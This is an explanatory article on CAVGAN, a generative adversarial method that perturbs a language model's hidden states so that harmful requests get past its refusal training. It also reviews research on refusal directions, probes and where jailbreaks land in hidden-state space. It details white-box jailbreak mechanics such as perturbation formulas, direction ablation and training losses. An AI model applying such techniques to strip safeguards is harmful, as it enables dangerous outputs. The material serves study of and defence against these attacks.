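# Generative adversarial networks that learn a language model's refusal boundary and generate attacks on it

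## Refusal training, hidden states and generative adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks trained against each other: one produces imitations, and the other learns to distinguish them from the real thing. The technique dates from 2014 and became known for its use with images. In *CAVGAN* (July 2025), Li, Ning and colleagues at Wuhan University applied it to the safety training of large language models. They trained one network to alter a language model's internal state so that a harmful request looks harmless to the model, and a second network to detect these disguised requests. They reported that the altered models mostly answered requests they would otherwise have refused, and that the second network could help defend the same models.

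### What happens to a request inside the model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The vectors go through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. Each layer updates every token's vector by mixing in information from the tokens before it and then transforming the result. A token's vector at a given layer is called a hidden state. Li and colleagues write the hidden state at layer $l$ as $h_l$. It is a point in a space of $d$ dimensions, where $d$ is in the thousands.

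In the final layer, the hidden state of the last token determines a probability for every possible next token. The model picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process. So when a reply opens with an apology instead of an answer, whatever led the model to apologize was in the hidden states of the request before the reply began. This is the reason to look there for the difference between refusing and complying.

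Language models learn to refuse requests late in training. A model trained only to predict internet text will continue almost anything, so developers train it further, and Li and colleagues name three usual methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example replies, including refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of replies, a second model learns to score replies as those people would, and training pushes the language model toward high scores. Direct preference optimization uses the same kind of comparison without a scoring model. All three methods adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how each layer transforms its vectors, without using an explicit rule for what to refuse. The model learns a tendency to refuse from examples, and even its developers don't know exactly where the boundary lies between requests it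 will refuse and requests it will answer.

A jailbreak is any input or intervention that makes a model comply with a request it was trained to refuse. The jailbreaks an attacker can use depend on their access to the model. An attacker with black-box access can send text and read the replies, either in a chat window or through an API, the interface through which other programs call a model. An API also provides some settings and occasionally the probabilities of a few likely tokens, but the model still runs on its owner's computers. Black-box attacks rely on wording, such as a template that hides the purpose of a request. White-box access means being able to read and change the weights and hidden states, which anyone can do with a model whose weights are public. A white-box attacker can use the model's internal calculations to search for a string that makes the model comply when appended to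 a request. They can also leave the text unchanged and add a vector, called a perturbation, to a hidden state while the model runs.

CAVGAN belongs to that last kind. Nobody can carry it out through a chat window, and this limits whom it threatens.

### The original network pair

The design that CAVGAN borrows comes from Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. Their generator $G$ takes random numbers $z$ and turns them into a sample, such as an image of a digit. Their discriminator $D$ takes a sample $x$ and outputs the probability that $x$ came from the real data. They compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police: each side's progress forces the other to improve, until the fakes are as good as the genuine notes. Both networks work on a single quantity, which the discriminator's training raises and the generator's training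 lowers:

$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

The first term is high when the discriminator gives real samples a probability near one, and the second is high when it gives generated samples a probability near zero. Training alternates between the two networks, updating the discriminator one or more times for each generator update (Goodfellow and colleagues updated it once).

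The generator receives no real data, only a gradient computed back through the discriminator. This gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the generator's output would make it look more real. Computing it requires access to the internals of the model that evaluates the output, a requirement attackers later had to work around.

Suppose the generator stands still for a moment. What should the discriminator output at some point $x$? Write $a$ for the density of real data there and $b$ for the density of generated data. That point contributes $a \log y + b \log(1-y)$ to $V$, where $y$ is the discriminator's output. Setting the derivative $a/y - b/(1-y)$ to zero gives $y = a/(a+b)$, which is to say

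$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

Where real samples are three times as common as generated ones, the discriminator's best output is 0.75. Substituting the optimal discriminator $D^*$ into the objective makes $V$ equal to $-\log 4$ plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between $p_{\text{data}}$ and $p_g$. This divergence measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero only when they are identical, so the generator does best when $p_g = p_{\text{data}}$. $D^*$ is then one half everywhere, and the discriminator can do no better than chance.

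This convergence result assumes that the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step and that training can change the generator's distribution directly. Training a real network changes its distribution only through its weights, and in that case the convergence results "do not apply", according to the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017). Actual training can fail because of vanishing gradients or mode collapse, among other problems.

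A second problem, which probably matters more for attacks, is that samples that fool the discriminator may not fool anything else. An output of one half means only that this discriminator cannot separate these two sets of samples. Tapal and Bagley (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Neural Biomarker Identification Systems*, trained a GAN to forge the brain-wave recordings that some experimental systems use to identify people. Their discriminator, which was meant to spot altered recordings, finished close to the theoretical end point, with an AUROC between 0.496 and 0.595 across eight sets of recordings. AUROC measures how well the discriminator ranks genuine recordings above forged ones, and 0.5 is chance. On one set, where the AUROC was 0.543, the authentication system that the forgeries were meant to fool accepted none of them.

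### From imitation to attack

A GAN used for an attack has to produce output that gets past a particular classifier as well as resembling real data. *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN* (Hu and Tan, 2017) describes an early example, MalGAN, which targeted a malware detector that the attacker could query but not inspect. The attacker knew which features the detector used but nothing about its algorithm.

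MalGAN represents each program as a row of 160 ones and zeros, each recording whether the program calls a particular system function. The generator takes a malicious program's row and some random numbers, and proposes calls to add. It never removes calls, because that might break the program. The real detector's verdict of "malware" or "benign" carries no gradient, so Hu and Tan trained a second network, the substitute detector, to reproduce those verdicts. In each round, the generator altered a batch of malware, the real detector labelled that batch and some benign programs, and the substitute learned the labels. The generator then changed to lower the substitute's estimate of the probability of malware. The substitute was trained only on the real detector's labels, so malware that the detector called benign was treated as benign.

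A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, detected 95.38% of the test malware before it was altered and 0.19% afterwards. When the attacker and detector learned from separate collections of programs, the detection rate still fell from 94.95% to 0.80%. The most resistant detector in that setting, a single decision tree, caught 2.11%. Hu and Tan also retrained the detector on the altered malware. It then caught all of it, but after one more pass of training the generator evaded it completely again, and the same happened in each of ten rounds. These results are for rows of features, and an attacker would still have to turn an altered row back into working malware.

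Hu and Tan also tested an older method, which changes one feature at a time by following a substitute's gradient, using a substitute trained only on ordinary programs. The random forest still detected 90.96% of the altered test malware. They attribute this to the alterations moving the malware into a region where the substitute had seen no examples, so it failed to imitate the real detector there. Retraining the substitute on altered programs cut detection to 46.18% on the programs used for retraining, but detection on new ones remained at 90.12%. MalGAN differs from the older method both in how it produces alterations and in how it trains the substitute, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of either difference.

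*Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced AdvGAN, whose generator takes an image and outputs a perturbation to add to it. CAVGAN's generator does the same with a hidden state. Earlier methods solved a new optimization problem for every image, but AdvGAN's generator, once trained, needs only one pass. It produced a thousand adversarial images in under 0.01 seconds, excluding training time, while the optimization method in the comparison took more than three hours.

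AdvGAN trains its generator with feedback from two networks. The discriminator compares perturbed images with originals and keeps the perturbations looking natural. A separate classifier represents the target and supplies the gradient toward the wrong label. Another term in the objective penalizes perturbations above a set size. Most of the attack's strength seems to come from the classifier, since in one test on handwritten digits the attack still succeeded 91.1% of the time without the discriminator's term in the objective, compared with 98.3% with it.

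An attacker with white-box access during training can use the target itself as that classifier, and afterwards the generator can run without access to it. Xiao and colleagues call this semi-whitebox. It has no real counterpart for hidden states, because the attacker has to insert the perturbation into the running model and so needs access during the attack too.

When the attacker can only query the target, the classifier has to be a copy trained on the target's answers. Xiao and colleagues tried two ways of training this copy. In the first, they trained it once, on ordinary images, and did not update it. In the second, they kept querying the target with the generator's latest output and updated the copy on the answers. They counted an attack as a success when the target gave the perturbed image the label the attacker had chosen.

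| Target classifier | Success with a fixed copy | Success with an updated copy |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, model A | 30.7% | 93.4% |
| Digits, model B | 66.6% | 90.1% |
| Digits, model C | 87.3% | 94.0% |
| Small photographs, ResNet | 10.3% | 78.5% |
| Small photographs, Wide ResNet | 13.3% | 81.8% |

The attack method stays the same here and only the treatment of the copy changes, but for the photographs that change turns a minor attack into a serious one. Model C looks like an exception because Xiao and colleagues gave their copy the same architecture as model C, and a copy built like its target apparently needs less correction.

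AdvGAN's semi-whitebox success rates ranged from only 5.6% to 29.5% against classifiers trained on adversarial images, when the attacker did not know about that defence.

*SEBA* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) used the same approach to attack software agents that steer simulated robots from camera images. The attack aimed to ruin the agent's performance over a whole run, so its stand-in, a "shadow" critic, estimates how much reward the agent will go on to collect when its view is perturbed. A discriminator again keeps the images plausible. On a walking task, the attack cut the agent's average reward from 944 to 36.

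Huang and colleagues then removed parts of the system one at a time. Without the discriminator, the images looked clearly less natural, but the reward barely changed on most tasks. When they trained the critic on clean images instead of perturbed ones, the attack weakened on all five tasks. The walking agent's reward rose back to 118, though the agent was still badly impaired. An attack can therefore do great damage even when its stand-in is somewhat wrong.

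In each of these systems, the attacker trains against a stand-in for the target's decision, and the stand-in is least reliable on the altered inputs that the generator learns to produce. MalGAN and AdvGAN addressed this by getting new answers from the target. CAVGAN's stand-in is its discriminator, which does both of the jobs that AdvGAN gave to separate networks. It learns from requests labelled harmful or harmless, with no record of which ones the model refused. The labels presumably match the model's refusals usually, but if the discriminator has learned some other difference between the two sets of requests, such as topic or phrasing, the generator can learn to fool it every time while the language model still refuses.

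## What a refusal boundary is and whether models have one

CAVGAN's discriminator can go wrong in this way because more than one surface divides hidden-state space into a harmful side and a harmless side. One follows the labels people give to requests, another follows which requests the model refuses, and a third is learned by a classifier trained on hidden states. These surfaces agree on most requests in a typical test set, which makes it easy to treat them as a single boundary. An attack works only to the extent that the surface it crosses matches the model's behaviour.

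### The label boundary, the refusal boundary and the probe boundary

An annotator labels each request harmful or harmless without looking at any model. The request produces a hidden state at layer $l$, so its label also applies to that point in hidden-state space. A label boundary is any surface that separates the harmful points from the harmless ones. A simple label boundary may not exist.

The refusal boundary depends on what the model does next. Take a hidden state $h$ at layer $l$, run the remaining layers, let the model write its reply, and call the probability of a refusal $R_l(h)$. The refusal boundary at that layer is the set of points where refusing and complying are equally likely:

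$$\{h : R_l(h) = \tfrac{1}{2}\}$$

This formula leaves out the hidden states of the other tokens, which later layers also read, so the same last-token state could lead to a refusal after one request and an answer after another. Nobody can write $R_l$ down, so the only way to find the boundary is to run the model and see whether it refuses.

A probe is a small classifier trained on hidden states to predict a label. The usual kind is linear, and here its output is the probability that the request is harmful:

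$$P(h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w^\top h + b)}}$$

Training chooses the vector $w$ and the number $b$ so that $P(h)$ is near one for harmful requests and near zero for harmless ones. The probe boundary is the flat surface where $P(h)$ is one half, or equivalently where $w^\top h + b = 0$, and $w$ is perpendicular to it. Training produces such a surface for any set of labels, even random ones, so the existence of a probe boundary alone is not evidence about the model.

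| Request | People's label | Model's reply | Output of an accurate probe trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless request that the model refuses | Harmless | Refusal | Harmless |
| Harmful request that the model answers | Harmful | Answer | Harmful |
| Successful jailbreak | Harmful | Answer | Depends on whether the disguise changes what the probe reads |

In the first two rows, the probe mispredicts the model's behaviour because it has learned the labels well. *EmoRSS* (2026) studies an example of the first row, harmless requests that models refuse because of their emotional wording. Unlike CAVGAN's discriminator, which learned from labels, the EmoRSS probes learned from which requests the model had refused and which it had answered, so their boundary is an estimate of the refusal boundary.

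### How well a flat surface separates the labels

Two sets of points are linearly separable if a flat surface can divide them completely. In $d$ dimensions, a flat surface can separate up to $d+1$ points in general position, no matter how they are split into two sets. Hidden states have thousands of dimensions, and the probes learned from only a few hundred requests, so perfect accuracy on the training requests would mean very little, and the probes need to be tested on new ones.

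Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, measured this at every layer of models from five families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They combined harmful requests from three public collections with harmless ones, drew 500 from the mix, and kept 30% for testing. They trained a linear classifier and a small neural network on the last token's hidden state at each layer. Both classifiers performed close to chance on the embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. Their accuracy approached 80% after one layer and passed 95% within a few more. Base models, which have had no safety training, gave about the same results as chat models.

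*Uncovering Safety Risks of Large Language Models through Concept Activation Vector* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method called SCAV. Its linear probes reached more than 95% test accuracy from the tenth or eleventh layer of Llama 2 and Vicuna, and more than 98% in the last layers. Accuracy was much lower in Alpaca, which had no safety training.

These results conflict. If Zhou and colleagues are right, models learn to separate harmful from harmless text during pretraining, and safety training only links refusal to that existing distinction. The Alpaca result suggests that safety training creates much of the separation. Alpaca is not a base model, and the two groups used different requests, so either difference might explain the conflict. But both groups also tested Llama 2 and Vicuna, and even on those models one group found good separation after a few layers and the other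 only after ten. The layer at which a probe starts to work evidently depends on the requests and set-up as well as the model.

The probes could also have scored well partly by detecting GPT-4's phrasing, because both groups took their harmful requests from published collections and had language models write the harmless ones. Zhou and colleagues take the chance-level result on the embeddings as evidence that their classifiers cannot overfit, but I doubt it shows much.

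In chat format, every request ends with the same formatting token, so before the first layer that token's embedding contains no information about harm or style for a classifier to learn. Consistent with this, the linear classifier's accuracy on the embeddings was 0.313 for all ten models in a related test with three classes.

In *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, Gao, Geng and colleagues (2024) collected 32,507 harmless, harmful and jailbreak prompts, ran them through Vicuna-7B, and concluded that harmful and harmless hidden states overlap and are not linearly separable in most layers. They attribute earlier findings of separability to small samples of around a hundred prompts. The warning about small samples is fair, but their evidence for the overlap is a projection of the hidden states onto two dimensions, where two clouds of points can overlap even when a flat surface separates them perfectly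 in the full space. A probe's accuracy on new prompts from the same collection would be a more direct test.

### Whether the model uses what a probe reads

A probe may detect information in a hidden state that the later layers don't use. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, classifiers separated harmful from harmless requests with high accuracy in both Llama-2-7B-chat and one version of Mistral-7B-Instruct. But as judged by GPT-4, Llama answered none of the undisguised harmful requests, while Mistral answered 38.7% of them. High probe accuracy therefore doesn't show that a model will refuse harmful requests.

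To look for what does differ, Zhou and colleagues converted hidden states from the middle layers into the tokens the model would produce if it stopped there. In Llama-2-7B-chat, harmless requests gave positive words and harmful requests gave negative ones, which later layers turned into the opening of an answer or a refusal. Base models showed no such pattern. Across seven chat models, those whose middle layers gave more uniform words for harmful requests tended to answer fewer of them (correlation −0.516). The relationship is loose, since the Mistral model that answered 38.7% of harmful requests gave more uniform words than Vicuna-7B, which answered 11.4%.

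Changing the hidden state is a better test because it shows whether the model's behaviour changes too. Xu and colleagues pushed the hidden states of harmful requests across the probe boundary in Llama-2-7B-chat, one layer at a time, and counted a reply as a success if it contained no refusal keywords. The push reduced refusals at layers 10, 20 and 30 but had no effect at layer 0, where the probe was inaccurate. They infer that when a layer separates the labels well, later layers probably use that separation to produce the reply.

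The result supports Xu and colleagues' inference but does not quite establish it. An inaccurate probe gives a more or less arbitrary direction, so the failure at layer 0 is not evidence that the layer lacks relevant information. The keyword count also treats garbled text as a success, as they acknowledge. In separate tests, their direction outperformed the directions from two earlier methods across a range of sizes and layers, which makes it less likely that any disturbance of the same size would have worked as well.

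They then tracked the probes' estimates through the later layers. When they perturbed only layer 10, the estimated probability of harm was low at that layer but rose again over the following ones. It stayed low when they perturbed layers 10 to 13. So the model can detect a harmful request at more than one layer, and activations moved across the boundary at one layer may return to the harmful side a few layers later.

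A similar fading occurs when researchers push a model toward refusal. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) added a harm direction at layer 10 of a multilingual model to make it refuse, but the boost to refusal tokens disappeared within about two layers and had no effect on the output. Adding the direction again at every generated token did bring back refusals. In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Jie and colleagues (2026) found redundant refusal-related features that stay inactive until earlier ones are suppressed, which may explain the recovery that Xu and colleagues saw.

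A probe can be trained on the model's behaviour instead of on labels, but this requires harmful requests that the model answers, and a well-trained model answers few. In *The Geometry of Jailbreaks*, Jennifer Xu sent Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct 800 harmful requests with suffixes optimized to make it comply, and obtained 752 refusals and only 47 harmful answers. Her detector ranked answers above refusals with an AUROC of 0.960. At a fixed threshold its accuracy was 88.3%, lower than the 94.2% it would have scored by calling every reply in the test set a refusal. The detector used hidden states from the first eight tokens of the reply, by which time the model may already have written an apology. It may therefore be recognizing a refusal in progress, which is easier than predicting one from the request.

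### One refusal direction or several

The simplest account of refusal comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They averaged the hidden states of 128 harmful requests and of 128 harmless ones, and subtracted one average from the other:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

They did this at every layer and at each token of the chat formatting that follows a request. This produced a set of candidate vectors based on the labels, and they picked the one that best controlled the model's refusals on a separate set of requests.

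To remove the direction, they subtracted each hidden state's component along it, where $\hat r$ is $r$ scaled to length one:

$$h' = h - \hat r \hat r^\top h$$

The experiments covered 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing the direction of $r$ at every layer and token made the models answer harmful requests that they normally refused. Adding $r$ at a single layer made them refuse harmless requests. For example, one model replied to a question about the health benefits of yoga by saying that the information could be dangerous.

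If refusal depended only on a hidden state's component along $r$, the refusal boundary would be flat and perpendicular to $r$. The experiments show only that moving far enough along $r$ usually crosses the boundary, so the boundary could still be curved or tilted.

Removing the direction doesn't always make a model comply with harmful requests, either. Arditi and colleagues also removed it by editing the models' weights, and measured attack success with the classifier from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Without a system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, the success rate on Llama 2 was 79.9% for the 7B model and 62.9% for the 70B model. With the default system prompt, it was 22.6% and 4.4%. The removed direction was the same in both conditions, so something else in the context still affects whether these models give harmful answers to harmful requests.

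The average difference $r$ and a probe's $w$ can also point in different directions. If both classes have the same bell-shaped spread, described by a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the best flat boundary is perpendicular to $\Sigma^{-1} r$. This is parallel to $r$ only in special cases, such as when the spread is equal in all directions. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) studied refusals due to lack of knowledge in Qwen3-1.7B. Its probe direction mostly reflected the words that open a refusal, while the average difference also reflected the topic of the question and how current it was. Safety refusals are a different behaviour, but the average difference between harmful and harmless requests could also reflect topic, because the two sets differ in topic too.

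*The Geometry of Refusal* (2025), by Wollschläger and colleagues, challenges the idea that a single direction controls refusal. According to *Minionese* (2026), they used gradients to search for directions that control refusal and found whole cones of them. Each cone consists of all positively weighted combinations of a few basic directions, so it contains infinitely many directions. This finding alone is consistent with a flat boundary, since any direction not parallel to a flat surface eventually crosses it. Their stronger argument is that some of these directions represent distinct mechanisms, which one can identify only by accounting for both linear and nonlinear effects.

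*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found a different direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, including safety refusals and refusals of tasks the model cannot do. But steering the model with any of these directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. This is roughly what one would expect if the directions were different ways of crossing the same boundary. Removing directions left other components of refusal in place, however, so the boundary probably depends on more than one component.

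The refusal direction can also vary with language. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) found that Belarusian's refusal direction closely matched English's, while Bashkir's was almost perpendicular to it at the layer used for the comparison. Bashkir's refusal signal was strongest several layers later. A boundary learned from English requests may therefore be unreliable for predicting which requests the same model refuses in Bashkir.

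In *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026) optimized text suffixes to suppress a model's refusal direction. Suppressing it across all layers and tokens worked better than targeting a single layer and token. They conclude that the model represents refusal throughout its computation. This is compatible with a single refusal direction, because Arditi and colleagues took their vector from one place but removed it everywhere. However, it is evidence against treating the boundary at one layer as the place where the model decides whether to refuse.

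The single-direction account has failed most clearly so far on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model that reasons in text before it answers. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), removing a direction taken from the end of the prompt reversed 4% of refusals on new requests, and removing one taken from the last token of the reasoning reversed none. Removing one averaged over the reasoning stopped 88% of refusals, but only by making the output incoherent. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) found that in four open models the reasoning text itself influences whether the model refuses. This is a reason to expect trouble with such models, because part of the decision comes after the end of the prompt, where most of these studies measure the hidden state.

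Even in ordinary chat models, some of what looks like refusal in late layers is only the wording of the reply. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) found that suppressing one set of refusal features at layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B changed some replies from first-person refusals to third-person warnings that the request was dangerous. A judge that looks for phrases such as "I cannot" could count such a warning as a successful attack.

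### Where jailbreak prompts land

A jailbreak prompt changes the text of a request but not the model, so the hidden states it produces show how a request can cross the refusal boundary without an added perturbation. Researchers disagree about where those states lie.

One account places jailbreaks among harmless requests in a model's internal representations. Gao and colleagues attribute it to He and colleagues (2024), who located the effect in the early layers, and to Zhao and colleagues (2024), who described a gradual drift from the harmful region to the harmless one. Gao and colleagues got different results with larger samples. When they used 5,000 harmless and 5,000 harmful prompts in the first set-up, instead of 100 of each, about half of the jailbreaks lined up with harmful requests. When they used 500 prompts of each type in the second, instead of 60, the jailbreaks moved away from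 both groups.

In *Jailbreak Antidote*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B mixed harmful and harmless requests together and put jailbreaks in clusters of their own, presumably because of their unusual style. In deeper layers, jailbreaks appeared between harmful and harmless requests. The evidence for this position is weak because it comes from a t-SNE plot, which keeps neighbouring points together but can distort the overall layout.

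Gao and colleagues place jailbreaks outside both groups. They propose that the harmful requests a model refuses form a compact region with a closed boundary, and that a jailbreak works by leaving that region in any direction. To test this, they pushed hidden states of harmful requests in random directions. The model resisted more than 99% of the requests when there was no push. Resistance fell as the distance grew, dropping sharply over a particular range at each layer.

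Random pushes are a good way to tell a closed boundary from a flat one. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a common size for models like Vicuna-7B, a random direction is almost parallel to any given flat surface. A push in that direction typically has to be about 64 times as long as the shortest path across, and half of all random directions lead away from the surface. Random pushes should therefore make the model comply at most about half the time if the boundary is flat, a limit that doesn't apply if it is closed. However, a large push can also damage the model's output, so increased compliance supports a closed boundary only if the replies remain coherent answers.

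Gao and colleagues' measurements suggest that the region's edge is blurred. Before they applied any defence, less than 40% of jailbreak states were inside the harmful region, which could still be a substantial share. In the middle layers the jailbreaks came closer to harmless requests, and in the deepest layers they partly overlapped the harmful region. These results all come from Vicuna-7B, a model with little safety training, and Gao and colleagues note that such models have unclear safety boundaries.

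By layer 5, Zhou and colleagues' linear classifier could also sort prompts into jailbreak, harmful and harmless with at least 97% accuracy in all ten models. But the jailbreaks came from three automated or template-based methods with distinctive styles, so a classifier could identify them by style alone, without detecting harm.

A prompt may also cross the refusal boundary while staying on the harmful side of the label boundary. *Minionese* describes experiments by Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found one direction for harmfulness at the tokens of the request and another for refusal at the tokens after it. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. Similarly, *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* reports that early signs of refusal often survive an attack that suppresses the final signal. In such cases, a probe can correctly classify a request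 as harmful while the model answers it. A generator trained to make that probe classify the model's states as harmless would remove a signal that these jailbreaks leave in place.

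## How the generator and discriminator are trained on hidden states

CAVGAN's generator learns to remove this signal by training against the discriminator. Both networks work on hidden states from one layer of a language model, and training them does not change the model's weights.

### From a request to a perturbation

The first three letters of CAVGAN stand for concept activation vector, a direction in hidden-state space that corresponds to an idea people can recognize, in this case whether a request is safe. Earlier methods calculated such a direction. Xu and colleagues took the vector $w$ of a linear probe whose output is the probability of harmful, and worked out the shortest perturbation that lowers this output to a chosen value $P_0$:

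$$\delta = \frac{\log\frac{P_0}{1-P_0} - b - w^\top h}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

At a given layer, $w$ sets the same direction for every harmful request, and the fraction sets how far each one moves. Li and colleagues replaced the formula with a neural network, which can give each request its own direction. They hoped the network's vectors would contain less irrelevant information than calculated ones, but they did not measure this.

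Li and colleagues built the training data for the generator and discriminator from 100 harmful requests in two public collections and 100 harmless counterparts that GPT-4 wrote. The language model processes each request, and the model's hidden state at one layer becomes a training example, labeled harmful or harmless. The researchers set aside a fifth of the data to compare layers and chose the layer where the attack worked best. Layers near the middle of the model did best.

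The generator is a multilayer perceptron with four layers, each as wide as the hidden state. It takes the hidden state $h$ of a harmful request and outputs a perturbation $G(h)$, which is added to $h$ to give the perturbed state $h + G(h)$. Unlike the generator of Goodfellow and colleagues, it has no random input, so it always produces the same perturbation for the same hidden state. For hidden states with 4,096 dimensions, the generator has at least 50 million weights, which it learns from no more than a hundred harmful requests.

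The discriminator is also a four-layer perceptron, but its layers narrow to a single number between zero and one. It is trained to separate the hidden states of harmless requests from those of harmful requests, both the originals and the versions perturbed by the generator.

The generator's training gradient comes only from the discriminator. It doesn't pass through the language model's later layers, even though those layers turn a perturbed state into a reply.

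### The losses and their notation

Li and colleagues use the letter $G$ for two different networks. In their statement of the problem, it is a classifier that outputs the probability that a request is harmful, and in their training equations it is the generator. With $G$ kept for the generator and $D$ for the discriminator, the training equations (numbers 3 to 6 in their paper) are

$$\mathcal{L}_G = \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}[\log D(h + G(h))]$$

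$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{real}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}[\log D(h)] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}[\log(1 - D(h))]$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{fake}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}[\log(1 - D(h + G(h)))]$$

$$\mathcal{L}_D = \mathcal{L}_{\text{real}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{fake}}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}$ and $\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}$ are averages over the hidden states of harmful and harmless requests, respectively. "Real" is used unusually in these equations, because the real samples include harmful states, which have the same label as the generated ones. The generator can therefore imitate only the real harmless states.

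The equations don't specify whether $D$ is the probability of harmful or of harmless, or whether training should raise or lower $\mathcal{L}_D$ and $\mathcal{L}_G$. Two combinations make sense. If $D$ is the probability of harmless, training has to raise both quantities. The discriminator then learns to output values near one for harmless states and near zero for harmful and perturbed ones, while the generator learns perturbations that push the output back toward one. If $D$ is the probability of harmful, training has to lower both quantities, and the networks learn the same distinctions and perturbations with the output values reversed.

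The paper supports either combination. Li and colleagues call the quantities losses, which training normally lowers, and their earlier classifier outputs the probability of the harmful class. But the terms have the same form as those in Goodfellow and colleagues' objective, which the discriminator is trained to raise. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* puts a minus sign in front of each term of that objective, so that training lowers it instead. CAVGAN's equations have no minus signs, and Li and colleagues may simply have left them out.

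The choice matters because the two combinations are not mathematically equivalent. Suppose harmless and harmful states are equally common at some point in hidden-state space, ignoring the perturbed ones, and let $y$ be the discriminator's output there. The point contributes $\log y + \log(1-y)$ to $\mathcal{L}_D$. This expression is highest at $y = \tfrac12$, the correct probability, and falls without limit as $y$ approaches zero or one. A discriminator that minimized it as written would push its output toward zero or one, and that output would no longer be a probability. The gradients also differ, which affects the stability of training. It is impossible to tell from the equations alone which version Li and colleagues ran; that would require their code.

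The symbols are also mixed up in the defence. Its equation compares $G(h)$ with a threshold between zero and one, which is impossible if $G$ is the generator, because the generator outputs a vector with thousands of components. In the accompanying text, the generator learns to spot disguised requests, but the discriminator receives the hidden state. The equation works if $G$ there means a discriminator that outputs the probability that a request is harmful. If training had made $D$ the probability that a request is harmless, the defence would have to use $1 - D$ to avoid warning about harmless requests.

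All of these difficulties disappear if $D$ is the probability of harmful, training lowers both losses, and the minus signs are explicit:

$$\mathcal{L}_D = -\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}[\log(1 - D(h))] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}[\log D(h)] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}[\log D(h + G(h))]$$

$$\mathcal{L}_G = -\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}[\log(1 - D(h + G(h)))]$$

These losses are the published expressions with $1 - D$ in place of $D$ and the signs reversed, so minimizing them is the same as maximizing the published expressions with $D$ as the probability of harmless. If the discriminator outputs 0.9 on a perturbed state, that state adds $-\log 0.9 \approx 0.11$ to the discriminator's loss and $-\log 0.1 \approx 2.30$ to the generator's. If the generator finds a perturbation that lowers the output to 0.1, the state adds 2.30 to the discriminator's loss and 0.11 to the generator's.

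### The limit on the perturbation

Li and colleagues define the attack's goal as making the classifier's probability of harmful as low as possible while keeping the perturbation no longer than some $\epsilon$, so that the perturbed state still means something to the model. Neither loss includes the perturbation's length, so in training they rely on normalizing the generator's weights to limit it indirectly.

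The strength of this limit depends on the kind of normalization, which they do not specify. If it prevents every layer of the generator from lengthening its input vector, then $G(h)$ cannot be longer than $h$, ignoring the constants that each layer adds. That would still allow $G(h) = -h$, a perturbation that erases the hidden state completely. If the normalization only fixes the length of each row of weights, the limit is even looser.

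Other attacks control the perturbation's length directly. The formula from Xu and colleagues gives the shortest perturbation that reaches the chosen probability. AdvGAN penalizes perturbations longer than a permitted length $c$ with the term $\max(0, \|G(x)\| - c)$, and Xiao and colleagues note that such a term can also stabilize training.

### The best possible discriminator

The derivation below shows where Li and colleagues' discriminator would end up with unlimited data and training, which they do not work out themselves. It extends Goodfellow and colleagues' argument from two distributions to three.

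Hold the generator fixed and consider one point in hidden-state space. Let $p_{\text{harmless}}$, $p_{\text{harmful}}$ and $p_{\text{gen}}$ be the densities there of harmless, harmful and perturbed harmful states, and let $y$ be the discriminator's output, the probability of harmful. The point contributes

$$-p_{\text{harmless}} \log(1-y) - (p_{\text{harmful}} + p_{\text{gen}}) \log y$$

to the discriminator's loss. The derivative is zero when $p_{\text{harmless}}/(1-y) = (p_{\text{harmful}} + p_{\text{gen}})/y$, and solving for $y$ gives

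$$D^*(h) = \frac{p_{\text{harmful}} + p_{\text{gen}}}{p_{\text{harmless}} + p_{\text{harmful}} + p_{\text{gen}}}$$

The loss gives equal weight to its averages over harmful, perturbed and harmless states, so two thirds of the training signal has the label "harmful". The discriminator's best output is therefore two thirds where all three kinds of state are equally dense. It falls below one half only where harmless states are denser than the harmful and perturbed ones combined.

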